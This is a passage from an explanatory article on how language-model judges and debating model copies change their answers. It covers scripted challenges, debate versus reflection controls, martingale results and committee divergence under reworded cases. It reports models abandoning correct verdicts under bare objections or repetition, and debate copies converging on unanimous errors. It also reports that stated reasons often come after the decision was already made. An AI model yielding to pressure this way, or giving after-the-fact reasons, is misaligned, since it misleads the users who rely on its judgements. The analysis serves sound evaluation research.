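| GPT-5.2 | no | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 6.1% | 21.3% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | yes | 11.7% | 18.8% |

Almost none of the changes by Claude Opus 4.6 were due to chance, but more than half of those by Grok-4.1 Reasoning could have been. After a single scripted challenge, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7% of its verdicts, about the same share as in the first stage. GPT-5 changed 32%, more than six times its first-stage average.

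The three models that reasoned before answering changed their verdicts least often when challenged, although they were fairly inconsistent when asked the same question again. In the most direct comparison, the reasoning version of Grok-4.1 changed its verdict almost four times as often as the non-reasoning version on identical repeats, but only about half as often when challenged. Reasoning may help a model defend a verdict even if it makes the verdict less predictable. However, the researchers set the temperature to 0 only for models that allow it, so differences in temperature may explain some of the inconsistency.

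The baseline is also imperfect because each run in the first stage started afresh, whereas a challenged model can see its earlier verdict and may stick to it. After one expression of mild doubt, only 0.5% of five-point verdicts changed, a lower rate than any model's average in the first stage. Chance may therefore change fewer verdicts within a conversation than between separate runs.

A better baseline would be to repeat the question in the same conversation without expressing any doubt, just as debate experiments use copies that revise alone as a control. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) includes this condition. Without a list of options to choose from, models gave up correct answers about 49% of the time when simply asked again, and 75% of the time when the message also suggested a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. Much of what looks like giving in to an objection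 may therefore come from being asked twice.

The Meta researchers chose borderline cases, which raised the rate at which scripted challenges changed verdicts. After ten rounds, these challenges had changed 18–29% of two-way verdicts on the borderline sample, compared with 12–20% on an ordinary sample from one safety dataset. The adapted challenges succeeded in about 70% of cases on both samples. Verdicts were most likely to change on items where the nine models had initially disagreed. This disagreement predicted changes better than a model's consistency across repeated runs did (an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.42).

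### Judging a statement and judging a speaker

A rebuttal can also interact with the wording of the original question. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, used 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Five models judged each answer twice, once as a statement ("The correct answer to... is...") and once as the reply of a speaker in a two-line conversation. Whenever a model judged correctly, the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, without giving a reason, and asked it to re-evaluate. The table shows accuracy before and after:

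| Model | True statement | Correct speaker | False statement | Incorrect speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 → 5.9% | 75.1 → 25.4% | 80.3 → 22.0% | 67.3 → 24.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6 → 2.6% | 75.4 → 12.4% | 90.4 → 66.4% | 78.5 → 57.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 → 21.1% | 84.4 → 55.8% | 75.9 → 53.0% | 64.4 → 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 → 0.1% | 25.7 → 0.6% | 83.5 → 12.0% | 85.5 → 52.5% |
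| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 → 0.2% | 37.0 → 0.0% | 79.7 → 17.0% | 77.8 → 21.5% |

Before the rebuttal, the first three models agreed with speakers more readily than with statements, whether the speakers were right or wrong. GPT-4o-mini's agreement rose by 15 points for right answers and 13 points for wrong ones. Its average accuracy hardly changed (from 70.2% to 71.2%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect. The two versions may not be fully equivalent, because a speaker can be correct without giving *the* correct answer to the question.

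The direction of this effect depends on the subject as well as the model. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) found almost no overall difference in how GPT-4o judged claims made by a speaker and claims presented as statements. But when a speaker made the claim, GPT-4o's agreement fell by about 26 points on GPQA's science questions and rose by 29 on quarrels from Reddit.

In *From Fact to Judgment*, the researchers challenged only correct judgements, so accuracy could only fall after the rebuttal. The experiment therefore measures how often models abandon a right answer, but not how often they correct a wrong one. In seven of ten comparisons across the five models, models kept a larger share of their correct judgements about speakers than about statements, although one of the paper's headings states that conversational framing reduces robustness. GPT-4o-mini, for example,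 kept 34% of its correct judgements about correct speakers and only 10% of those about true statements.

Whether the model had said yes or no often mattered more. Mistral kept 5% of its correct yes answers about statements but 73% of its correct no answers. This may be partly because the rebuttal called "the previous answer" incorrect, which could mean either the model's own yes or no or the answer contained in the statement it was judging. A model that took it to mean the answer in the statement would change a yes to a no but leave a no unchanged.

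### Correction and drift

A changed answer is a correction if something justified the change, such as new evidence or a mistake in the model's earlier reasoning, and drift if only pressure or repetition caused it. A right final answer doesn't prove that the change was a correction, because a model that changes its answer after every objection will sometimes be right by chance. Telling correction from drift requires challenging both right and wrong answers.

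Suppose that there are two possible verdicts and that a model is right with probability a. If it abandons right verdicts with probability d and wrong ones with probability c, then

accuracy after the challenge = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Reconsidering improves accuracy only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, c is the share of its wrong verdicts that it corrects, and d is the share of its right verdicts that it abandons. A model that starts out 80% accurate must therefore correct wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

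When the models in *Jagged Judges* were challenged on tasks with known answers, most of their changes were away from the right answer (56–63% after scripted challenges and 70% after adapted ones). Corrections were a statistically significant majority of changes in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge.

These figures don't show that the models yielded indiscriminately. Suppose a model is right about 75 of 100 items and changes 25 verdicts, 15 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. It has changed 20% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, so it was more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one. Its accuracy still falls from 75% to 70%, because it started with three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

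Rabbani and colleagues accept that changing an answer can be appropriate on a subjective question or in response to strong counter-evidence. They argue that their rebuttal gave no evidence at all, so a trustworthy judge should have kept its answer or asked for a reason. But a bare objection can be evidence if people object more often when an answer is wrong. Suppose that a model is 80% sure of an answer, and that users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is

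(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%

so the model would have good reason to reconsider. In the experiment, the objection followed every correct answer and carried no information, but the models had no way of knowing that.

This defence doesn't cover repetition, since hearing the same doubt from the same person a tenth time adds almost nothing. The clearest sign of drift in *Jagged Judges* is therefore that, under repeated mild doubt, the share of changed verdicts on the five-point scale grew from 0.5% after one round to 12.3% after ten.

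When advice has no known right answer, a change in the model's judgement should be assessed by whether it depends on the content of the objection. A user who adds that they need the $8,000 for next month's rent has given a reason against investing it in the startup, unlike a user who only repeats that they are unsure. An experimenter could test for drift by objecting to a "yes" in some runs and to a "no" in others, with equally weak reasons each time, and checking whether the model gives way in both cases.

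*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes another way to separate the effect of an argument from that of conversational pressure. A model receives a counterargument either as a user's reply to its answer or side by side with that answer, in which case it is asked to choose the more accurate one. If it accepts the counterargument only when it comes from the user, the argument itself did not persuade it. A model could do well on such tests by never changing its mind, so the tests also need to include valid objections. *AfriSyCo* (2026) mentions a benchmark, SycoBench-600, that separately measures resistance to misleading pressure and acceptance of genuine corrections.

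## Three copies of a model in debate, compared with three that rethink alone

In multi-agent debate, a model faces objections from other copies of itself that have worked on the same question and give their reasons. These reasons give it more information about why it might be wrong than a bare objection would. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023. Several copies first answer separately. In each later round, every copy receives the question, its own previous response and the others' previous responses, and answers again. All the copies revise at the same time, and a majority vote after the last round decides the group's answer.

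In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used a reflection control to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of simply thinking again. In this control, each copy gets the same message for the same number of rounds, but without the other copies' responses.

The researchers ran three copies of each of three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) in same-model groups at temperature 1. Their benchmark, MAD Bench, has 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety. The questions include whether bats are blind and whether a school should group pupils by ability. There is a reference answer for 1,700 questions, though sometimes this is only the behaviour the researchers expect, such as refusing a harmful request.

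### Small gains and more shared errors

After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was right slightly more often than the majority of the three initial answers. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points for both Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma. Llama's rise of 0.5 points (from 77.3% to 77.8%) could be due to chance, and it combines a fall of about 4 points on knowledge questions with a similar rise on safety questions.

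Batra and colleagues describe this comparison as matched for compute, but the initial vote uses three answers and the debate uses twelve. A vote over twelve separate answers would probably do a little better than a vote over three, which could eliminate a one-point gain from debate. The reflection control uses as many answers as the debate. Compared with that control, the gains for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance. Llama's gain was clearer, mainly because reflection made Llama less accurate.

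Debate had a more consistent effect on unanimous errors, where all three copies give the same wrong answer. The share of questions with a unanimous error was higher with debate than with reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen (9.8% versus 6.6%, after rounding), 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama (19.2% versus 11.8%).

When more errors are unanimous, errors are harder to notice, even if the total number doesn't rise. After debate, the Qwen group was wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%. A user who relied on split votes to decide which answers to check would therefore have caught only about one error in ten.

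Longer debates leave even fewer split votes. Batra and colleagues continued for twelve rounds on a subset of 600 questions. After debate, the copies agreed unanimously on 94–99% of the questions that had initially split them, depending on the model, compared with about 36% after reflection. Across all 600 questions, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 0.7% after debate and 16.4% after reflection.

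### Effective independent voters

Three matching answers are strong evidence only if the copies could easily have made different mistakes. Suppose that each copy's answer has variance v, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and that any two copies' answers have a correlation of ρ. The average of the three then has a variance of v(1 + 2ρ)/3. The average of n independent answers has a variance of v/n, so the three copies are worth

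effective independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The formula gives three voters when the correlation is zero, 1.5 when it is 0.5, and one when the copies are always right or wrong together.

The three copies were equivalent to 1.02–1.07 independent voters on the questions that had initially divided them after twelve rounds of debate, and to 1.70–2.10 after twelve rounds of reflecting alone. The correlations calculated from the formula are roughly 0.90–0.97 with debate and 0.21–0.38 without it.

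Choosing questions on which the copies disagreed makes the copies look more independent than they usually are. After three rounds on all the questions with reference answers, the three copies were equivalent to 1.07 independent voters with debate and 1.27–1.62 without it. Copies of one model tend to find the same questions easy or hard, so they are far from independent even if they never communicate, and debate removes most of the independence that remains.

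This measure can't show whether another debate on the same question would reach the same answer. Three copies may all be right because the question is easy for the model, or because one of them happened to start with the right answer and persuaded the others. Distinguishing these cases requires repeating the debate several times.

### Revisions that come before the reasons

A debate transcript usually shows a copy discussing the other responses and then changing its answer. To find out when the change happens, Batra and colleagues stopped copies that were going to change their answers before they had written any reasoning, and forced them to answer at once. The table shows how often this forced answer already matched the one they went on to give:

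| Model | After reading the other copies | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

At least about half of the changes in debate were therefore settled before the copy began writing its reasons. The reasons may still sound as if they led to the decision, so a transcript is weak evidence of how the copies came to change their judgements.

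The researchers tested on Qwen whether the timing of the forced answer explained the difference between debate and reflection. When they added neutral filler, the sentence "Let me work through this carefully" repeated many times, a gap of 47 points remained. When they added the model's reasoning about an unrelated question, the gap shrank to 4.6 points, mostly because the reflection figure rose to 48.0%. The debate figure fell only to 52.6%. Unrelated reasoning may make a model less likely to keep its earlier answer, whether or not it has read another copy's answer.

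A copy that decides early may still have used the arguments, because it can process them as it reads. Batra and colleagues removed either the reasoning or the final answer from the other copies' messages and measured how the odds of the other copy's answer against the reader's old one changed. For Qwen, the answer alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7.

The stated source of a response also affected how much weight the models gave it. Presenting another copy's response as the model's own earlier response, with the wording unchanged, multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Describing the source as having a strong rather than a poor track record multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 6.7, while describing it as a professor rather than an ordinary member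 of the public multiplied them by at most 2.2. All three models gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a source with no description.

### Why discussion need not improve the average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves each copy's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Their model works like an urn. Suppose that a copy's urn contains A balls, each marked with an answer, and that a share p carry the right one. The copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. In every round it reads n answers and adds a matching ball for each. If the copies it reads are right with the same average probability p, it will see np right answers on average, so

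expected new share = (Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

For example, if six of the ten balls in an urn are right and the copy reads three answers, the urn gains three balls, of which an average of 1.8 are right. The expected share is then 7.8 out of 13, which is still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The share can still rise or fall in any particular debate.

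The proof assumes that the answers a model reads from other copies are, on average, as likely to be right as its own, which is reasonable for copies of the same model. It also assumes that every answer has the same influence, whether it is right or wrong and however good its reasoning. This second assumption rules out the main way debate is supposed to help, which is that better arguments persuade more. The theorem therefore describes debates in which argument quality makes no difference, but it can't prove that real debates are like this.

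Discussion can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when the average accuracy of its members doesn't change. If three copies are each right 60% of the time, independently, on a question with two possible answers, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they then discuss the question until they all agree, and each copy is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because it always matches each copy's answer.

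Choi and colleagues' experiments partly fit this picture. They gave seven benchmarks to groups of five copies, and the table shows the average accuracy when every copy read every other:

| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | After two rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

On average, Qwen's groups were about as accurate as a single copy after debating, as the theory predicts for groups that reach full agreement. Llama's groups lost only part of the benefit of voting. But on simple arithmetic, one Qwen copy was right 81% of the time, a vote 99% and a five-round debate only 67%. Neutral mixing of answers is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the discussion probably moved copies towards wrong answers on this task.

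The theory also suggests that making right answers harder to give up would help. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in every right answer, Qwen's average accuracy rose to more than 82%. Nobody has the key in practice, so they also tried having copies keep any answer that matched the majority, or adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. These rules raised Qwen's accuracy to 74–76%, still slightly below a simple vote.

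### Agreement within a run, disagreement between runs

A debate can make the members of a group agree more with each other while making the group's answer less repeatable. The illustration that follows is simplified and uses invented numbers.

Three copies answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The variance of one answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By the law of total variance, this is the sum of the variance between runs and the average variance within a group, where a run is the whole procedure from the first answers onwards. The share of right answers in a group of three has a variance of 0.24/3 = 0.08 between runs, which leaves an average variance of 0.16 within a group.

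Now suppose that the copies imitate one another at random until they all agree, without favouring either the right answer or the majority. Each of the three starting answers is equally likely to win, so the group ends up right with probability 0.6:

| | Within the group | Between runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| After neutral copying | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

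Running the procedure again would give a different unanimous answer 48% of the time. All of the noise now lies between runs, so someone who saw only one run would see three matching answers and might wrongly conclude that the discussion had removed the noise.

The comparison is less dramatic if the group would otherwise have voted. Two separate votes by three such copies would already disagree 45.6% of the time, so copying makes the verdict only slightly less repeatable. The cost is greater when the copies are more reliable. If each is right 80% of the time, two votes disagree in 19% of cases and two groups that have copied their way to agreement disagree in 32%. (A slightly reworded question can also change a committee's verdict, which adds to this noise.)

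Under neutral copying, a group that starts with a 2–1 split should end with the majority's answer two-thirds (67%) of the time. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, groups that started this way and became unanimous within three rounds chose the majority's answer in 76% of cases for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. This suggests a pull towards the majority, although Llama's margin of error extends down to 67%.

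The evidence for such a pull is weaker than it looks, because the 67% applies to groups that continue until they agree. A 2–1 majority needs to win over only one copy, so when it wins, it tends to win quickly. If each copy picks one of the three latest answers at random in every round, about 73% of the groups that are unanimous by the third round will have kept the majority's answer. The results for Qwen and Llama are compatible with 73%, and only Gemma's (with a margin of error from 76% to 89%) is clearly higher.

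Neutral copying can't explain the accuracy results as easily. It should have made the groups less accurate than their initial vote, but in these experiments they were slightly more accurate. Some correct minorities must therefore have won more often than they would by chance. There is a sign of this in Llama's groups, where 36% of those that ended up unanimously right had overturned the initial majority, compared with 20% of those that ended up unanimously wrong.

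### What repeated debates show

Testing whether debate moves variation from within groups to between runs requires repeating the whole debate many times, and few experiments do this. Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, ran theirs three times. Two copies of a model looked at a product's picture and description and chose an attribute that the text didn't state, such as the shape of a pendant. The table shows the average accuracy of one copy over 1,610 products, and the standard deviation of accuracy between runs before and after one round of debate:

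| Model | Accuracy before | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.6% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 76.2% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 70.7% | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 46.7% | 2.66 | 3.94 |

Huang and Caragea conclude that debate makes strong models more stable and weak ones less stable. The two strongest and two weakest models fit this pattern, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 were about equally accurate, and one became more stable while the other became less stable.

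The experiment also doesn't show whether debate makes answers more or less repeatable, because three runs are far too few to measure a spread. When two standard deviations each come from three runs, one must be about six times the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The largest ratio here is about two. If chance affected each product separately, the standard deviation between runs of 1,610 products could not exceed about 1.25 points. Phi's was more than twice that even before the debate, so something probably shifted whole runs at once, such as a difference in how the software read the replies.

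Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, also ran each debate three times. They used groups of ten copies, which answered alone in the first round and revised in the next two, and included a reflection control in which the copies revised alone. Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems had a standard deviation between runs of no more than 0.8 points in any condition. The largest standard deviation in the study was 4.8 points, for Ministral copies that revised alone. That is too small to explain the 28-point difference between those copies and the ones that debated, but it gives little indication of how often a group would change its answer to a particular question from one run to the next.

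### When discussion leaves a group more divided

Even the increase in agreement isn't universal. In this table, agreement is the average share of the ten copies in Bertalanič and Fortuna's groups that gave the most common answer after the last round:

| Model and test | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone | Group accuracy, debate | Group accuracy, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 83.5% | 73.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
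| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 67.6% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 42.3% | 55.2% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, academic questions | 90.1% | 81.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic questions | 79.6% | 64.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, academic questions | 83.5% | 84.1% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Debate made copies of Qwen agree with each other more on both tests, and it did the same for Llama, but it made copies of Ministral agree much less on mathematics. Ministral copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other copies' responses.

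A limit on the length of replies may have caused part of this. Copies had 350 tokens for each mathematics answer, and reading other solutions made Ministral write more. In a trial of the academic questions with the same limit, the software couldn't read 82.2% of Ministral's answers because the replies hit the limit. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 tokens for that test, the rate at which Ministral copies adopted the group's most common answer rose from 19.5% to 80.5%. They kept the 350-token limit for mathematics, so unfinished replies may account for some of the apparent disagreement there.

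Debate was less accurate than revising alone in all six comparisons, though Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In a further control, the copies received solutions to unrelated problems. On mathematics, Qwen did better with these (63.2%) than with solutions to the problem it was working on (58.8%).

Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that Qwen's copies improved individually and that voting then spoiled the result. Their reason is that the copies corrected a larger share of their wrong answers (18.9% on the academic questions) than the share of right answers they changed to wrong ones (12.9%). But at an accuracy of 60%, this amounts to correcting 7.6% of all answers and changing 7.7% from right to wrong, so these rates give no reason to think that the copies improved.

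Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, report a sharper rise in disagreement. Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered medical questions, read one another's responses and answered again. The share of questions without a majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% on one set of exam questions and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. With Llama 3.3 70B, only 2% of questions had no majority answer after debate.

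Reading one another's answers seems unlikely, on its own, to make copies that nearly always had a majority scatter so widely. Wang and Yang's accuracy figures give another reason for doubt. On the first set, 84.2% of the group's answers were right after debate, although only 84.8% of questions had a majority. If questions without a majority counted as wrong, the group must have been right 99% of the time when it had one, which is implausible for a model that started at about 84%. The accuracy calculation probably treated missing or tied answers differently, and some of the new disagreement may come from replies that the software couldn't parse.

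Wang and Yang also tried a format that required each copy to state specific claims, support each with a medical fact, and say whether it agreed with the others' claims. This reduced the share without a majority to 0.4% on the first set. Accuracy with this format was 2.4 points lower than with a simple vote, but the difference could be due to chance.

Copies that agreed on an answer did not necessarily agree on the reasons for it. After ordinary debate, Wang and Yang's software found fewer contradictions between their explanations, but it also rated the explanations as less similar in meaning. The software could compare only copies that shared an answer, so the comparison omitted questions that left the group divided, which were probably harder. Wang and Yang calculate that this omission could explain the fall in contradictions.

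### When debate beats a vote

Some debates do better than neutral copying would allow. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale result as a baseline and ask what a group needs in order to beat it. At least one copy must find the right answer, and the group must then recognise it even if most copies disagree. Their formula compares the final answer with a vote on the initial ones:

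gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions where at least one copy starts with the right answer but the initial vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that the group gets right after discussion. N is the share where no copy starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of these that the group gets right after discussion. V is the share where the initial vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that the group gets wrong after discussion.

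In the illustration, three copies are each right 60% of the time. Only one copy is right on 28.8% of questions (H), none is right on 6.4% (N), and the majority is right on 64.8% (V). With neutral copying, the group reaches the right answer in a third of the cases where only one copy starts out right, which adds 9.6 points. It also switches to the wrong answer in a third of the cases where exactly two start out right, which subtracts 14.4 points, so accuracy falls from 64.8% to 60%. If the group still switched to the wrong answer in a third of those 2–1 cases, it would have to reach the right answer in half of the cases with one right copy to match a simple vote.

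This ability seems to vary between models. Under the same procedure, Zhao and colleagues found no gain over voting for Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B. They also compared debate between four copies of Qwen3-4B with a vote over 20 separate answers, which used about the same amount of compute. Across eight tests, debate averaged 74.79% and the vote 71.58%.

Most of that difference comes from one test of 60 questions about morality, on which debate was right 50% of the time and the vote 30%. Across the other seven tests, debate's average advantage was 0.8 points, and it did worse on two of them. Debate may help a great deal with a particular kind of question, but 60 questions from one subject are weak evidence for a general claim.

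MADIAVE also reports that debate beats voting at equal numbers of model calls. GPT-4o scored 87.91% when two copies debated for five rounds, compared with 86.69% for a vote over ten separate answers. However, the debate figure combines the best round for each product type, such as the fifth for clothing and the second for jewellery, and choosing those rounds requires already knowing the right answers. The paper gives 86.83% for the fifth round alone, though its scores for the separate product types imply about 87.2%. Either way, the advantage over voting is at most about half a point, roughly the size of the run-to-run spread. Stopping after the second round gave 87.42% with only four calls, so if debate helped GPT-4o at all, one exchange of views was enough.

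## Five-agent committees given slightly reworded cases

An experiment published in March 2026 tested whether a tiny initial difference, such as a synonym in the description of the case, grows as members of a committee respond to one another. Committees of five models discussed public policy for 20 rounds, with about 20 runs per condition. Three runs are too few to show whether discussion makes a group's answer less repeatable.

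The 12 cases covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In one health case, the committee chose between a single public insurer, a public insurer alongside private ones, and several insurers under strict price controls. In each round, every member received the case, a table of everyone's current position and a selection of earlier arguments. It replied with its own argument and numbers showing how strongly it favoured each option.

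The researchers ran two tests. In the replay test, all five members were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, running at temperature 0 on a single GPU with fixed settings. Repeating a discussion reproduced it word for word, so chance could not explain any differences that appeared when the researchers changed only the text of the case. They used 20 wordings that they had checked by hand for equivalent meaning. In the rerun test, they repeatedly sent an identical case to commercial models at temperature 0, so wording could not explain any differences between runs.

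### How fast runs move apart

A committee's position in any round is the average of its members' preferences, which are shares that add up to one. If one run stands at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another at (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. The researchers averaged this distance over all pairs of runs to get D(t) for each round t, and then fitted a growth rate λ to rounds 3 to 20:

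D(t) ≈ D(3) × e^(λ(t − 3))

Over those 17 rounds, the distance grows by a factor of e^(17λ). For the health insurance case in the rerun test, the rates translate like this:

| Committee | Growth rate | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, a role for each member | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Five models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5 times |

This growth is limited because two committees can be at most √2 apart, which happens when each puts all its weight on a different option. With 20 runs and three options, the average distance is largest when seven runs put all their weight on one option, seven on another and six on the third, which gives (133/190) × √2, or about 0.99. The average distance can therefore grow fivefold only if it was at most about 0.2 in round 3.

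A positive rate shows that the runs were generally further apart late in the discussion than early on. It is much weaker evidence that small differences multiply steadily, as they do in chaotic systems such as the weather, and the researchers don't claim to have proved chaos. The formula describes smooth growth, but a single jump can also produce a positive rate. If the distance stays level for nine rounds, doubles, and then stays level for another nine, the fitted rate is 0.058, which the formula translates into growth by a factor of 2.7.

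### Twenty wordings, no randomness

In the replay test, the discussions diverged over the rounds, and different wordings often led to different final recommendations. Each case's score was the share of the 20 wordings that did not produce the most common recommendation. A score of 60% would mean that only eight wordings produced it, barely more than in an even three-way split.

With no run-to-run noise, the change of wording must have caused every one of these differences. But a framing effect has to be systematic, and these differences may not be. When a discussion is delicately balanced, any edit may change its outcome, so the wording acts like the seed of a random number generator. For example, a committee might recommend a public insurer when the case uses "choose" and private insurers when it uses "select", even though neither word favours either option.

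An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by adding a meaningless detail, such as a random reference number, to each wording and running each wording with many different numbers. If the committee still recommended private insurers more often under "select", the word would have a systematic effect. If the recommendations were equally mixed under both words, the committee would be unstable. Removing the model's randomness makes the two possibilities harder to tell apart, because each wording then gives one fixed answer, however close the decision was.

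### Identical cases, different recommendations

The researchers also gave committees of GPT-4.1-mini six wordings of an immigration case. The committees chose a humanitarian admission policy when the case used the original wording, a formal one, a legalistic one or one with synonyms, but a points system when the wording was passive or conversational. The researchers took this as evidence that phrasing affects the outcome even when the meaning is the same.

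However, identical reruns of the same case disagreed at least as much:

| Immigration case, GPT-4.1-mini | Growth over 17 rounds | Runs departing from the most common recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, temperature 0 | 4.2 times | 9 of 20 |
| Roles, temperature 0.7 | 4.0 times | 8 of 20 |
| Roles, temperature 0, chair's role removed | 1.7 times | 0 of 20 |
| No roles, temperature 0 | 1.1 times | 0 of 20 |
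| Roles, temperature 0, six wordings | 1.7 times | 2 of 6 |

If identical runs choose one option 55% of the time and the other 45%, six runs will split 3–3 or 4–2 about 77% of the time. The results from the six wordings are therefore no evidence that wording has an effect beyond random variation.

Nine of 20 runs of an identical case departed from the most common recommendation, so two runs picked at random would disagree at least 52% of the time. A single run is therefore a poor guide to what the committee would recommend if it were given the same case again.

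Raising the temperature hardly changed this. Across eight temperatures from 0 to 0.7, 73 of 160 runs with roles departed from the most common recommendation at their temperature, compared with one of 160 without roles. Rounding errors seem to be enough to make the runs diverge even at temperature 0.

The growth rate also can't be used to infer the share of decisions that changed. In the table, the distance grew by the same factor among the six wordings as among the 20 committees without a chair, but the recommendation changed in two of the six wordings and in none of the 20 committees. Runs may still be close together after a large relative increase, and even a small increase can change the recommendation if the committee is near the boundary between two options.

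### Roles and mixed committees

In committees with roles, the members were instructed to act as the chair or to speak for welfare, rights, equity or security. Without roles, copies of one model receive almost the same prompt and tend to start with the same opinion, so they have few disagreements for discussion to resolve one way or the other. On the immigration case, a majority always formed in the first round.

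In this case, the chair was responsible for most of the instability. It changed its favourite option 2.8 times per run on average, while every other member averaged less than one change. Without the chair's role, all 20 runs gave the same recommendation, but the typical committee took 16 rounds to reach a majority instead of two. Removing the role also lowered the growth rate in the other four cases tested, though less clearly in most of them.

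The effect of roles looks less general across all 12 cases. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini committees with roles had a higher growth rate than those without in six cases and a lower one in the other six. The average rate was 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without, or growth by factors of 1.9 and 1.5. Without the immigration case, those factors are 1.7 and 1.6. In one AI governance case, the committee with roles hardly moved apart, with a rate of 0.003.

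On the immigration case, committees made up entirely of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok-3 also moved apart faster with roles than without. But GPT-4.1-mini was unusual in being almost perfectly stable without roles. The other four models had growth factors between 1.7 and 3.2 in that condition.

This also complicates the result for mixed committees. The five-model committee diverged faster than the GPT-4.1-mini committee on the health insurance case, but it included a Gemini model that, in a uniform committee, was much less stable than GPT-4.1-mini on the immigration case. The faster divergence may therefore come from the models that were added rather than from mixing. The right comparison would be the average of five uniform committees, one for each model. Roles also didn't add to the effect of mixing, since the mixed committee was more stable with roles than without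 them.

### Shorter memory

The researchers normally showed members a window of the 15 previous arguments, which is about three rounds if all five members speak in each. Cutting the window to three arguments slowed the growth of differences in all four cases tested, and cutting it to one slowed it in both cases tested. They conclude that committees amplify differences partly by reusing their own earlier arguments. If an unusual argument stays in the window for several rounds, more members can respond to it, and their responses stay in the window too.

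Shorter memory also means less discussion. With a window of three, a member can't see everyone's arguments from the last round, although the table still shows their positions. Batra and colleagues found that another copy's reasoning changed Qwen's answers more than its answer alone did, so hiding arguments may remove the stronger influence. In the extreme, members who see nothing of each other are five separate voters, and the committee would gain stability by losing whatever the discussion was supposed to contribute. That loss can't be measured on policy cases with no right answer.

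### Where one token can change a discussion

At temperature 0, a small disturbance can change which token a model chooses only where the two leading candidates are nearly tied. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tested whether committee discussions branch at such near-ties.

They used the health insurance case and the same small Qwen model, without roles, and first checked that they could replay the discussion exactly. They then picked tokens near the start of five messages. Some were only slightly more likely than the second most likely token, and others were much more likely. At each position, they made one small change to the model's hidden state, late in its processing, and let it continue as usual. They counted a trial as a branch if the text changed within the next ten tokens.

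The nearly tied positions branched in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) and the clear-cut ones in none of 2,560. The totals include trials without any nudge, as a check, and some nudges were enormous. Subtracting the published subtotals shows how much the size mattered:

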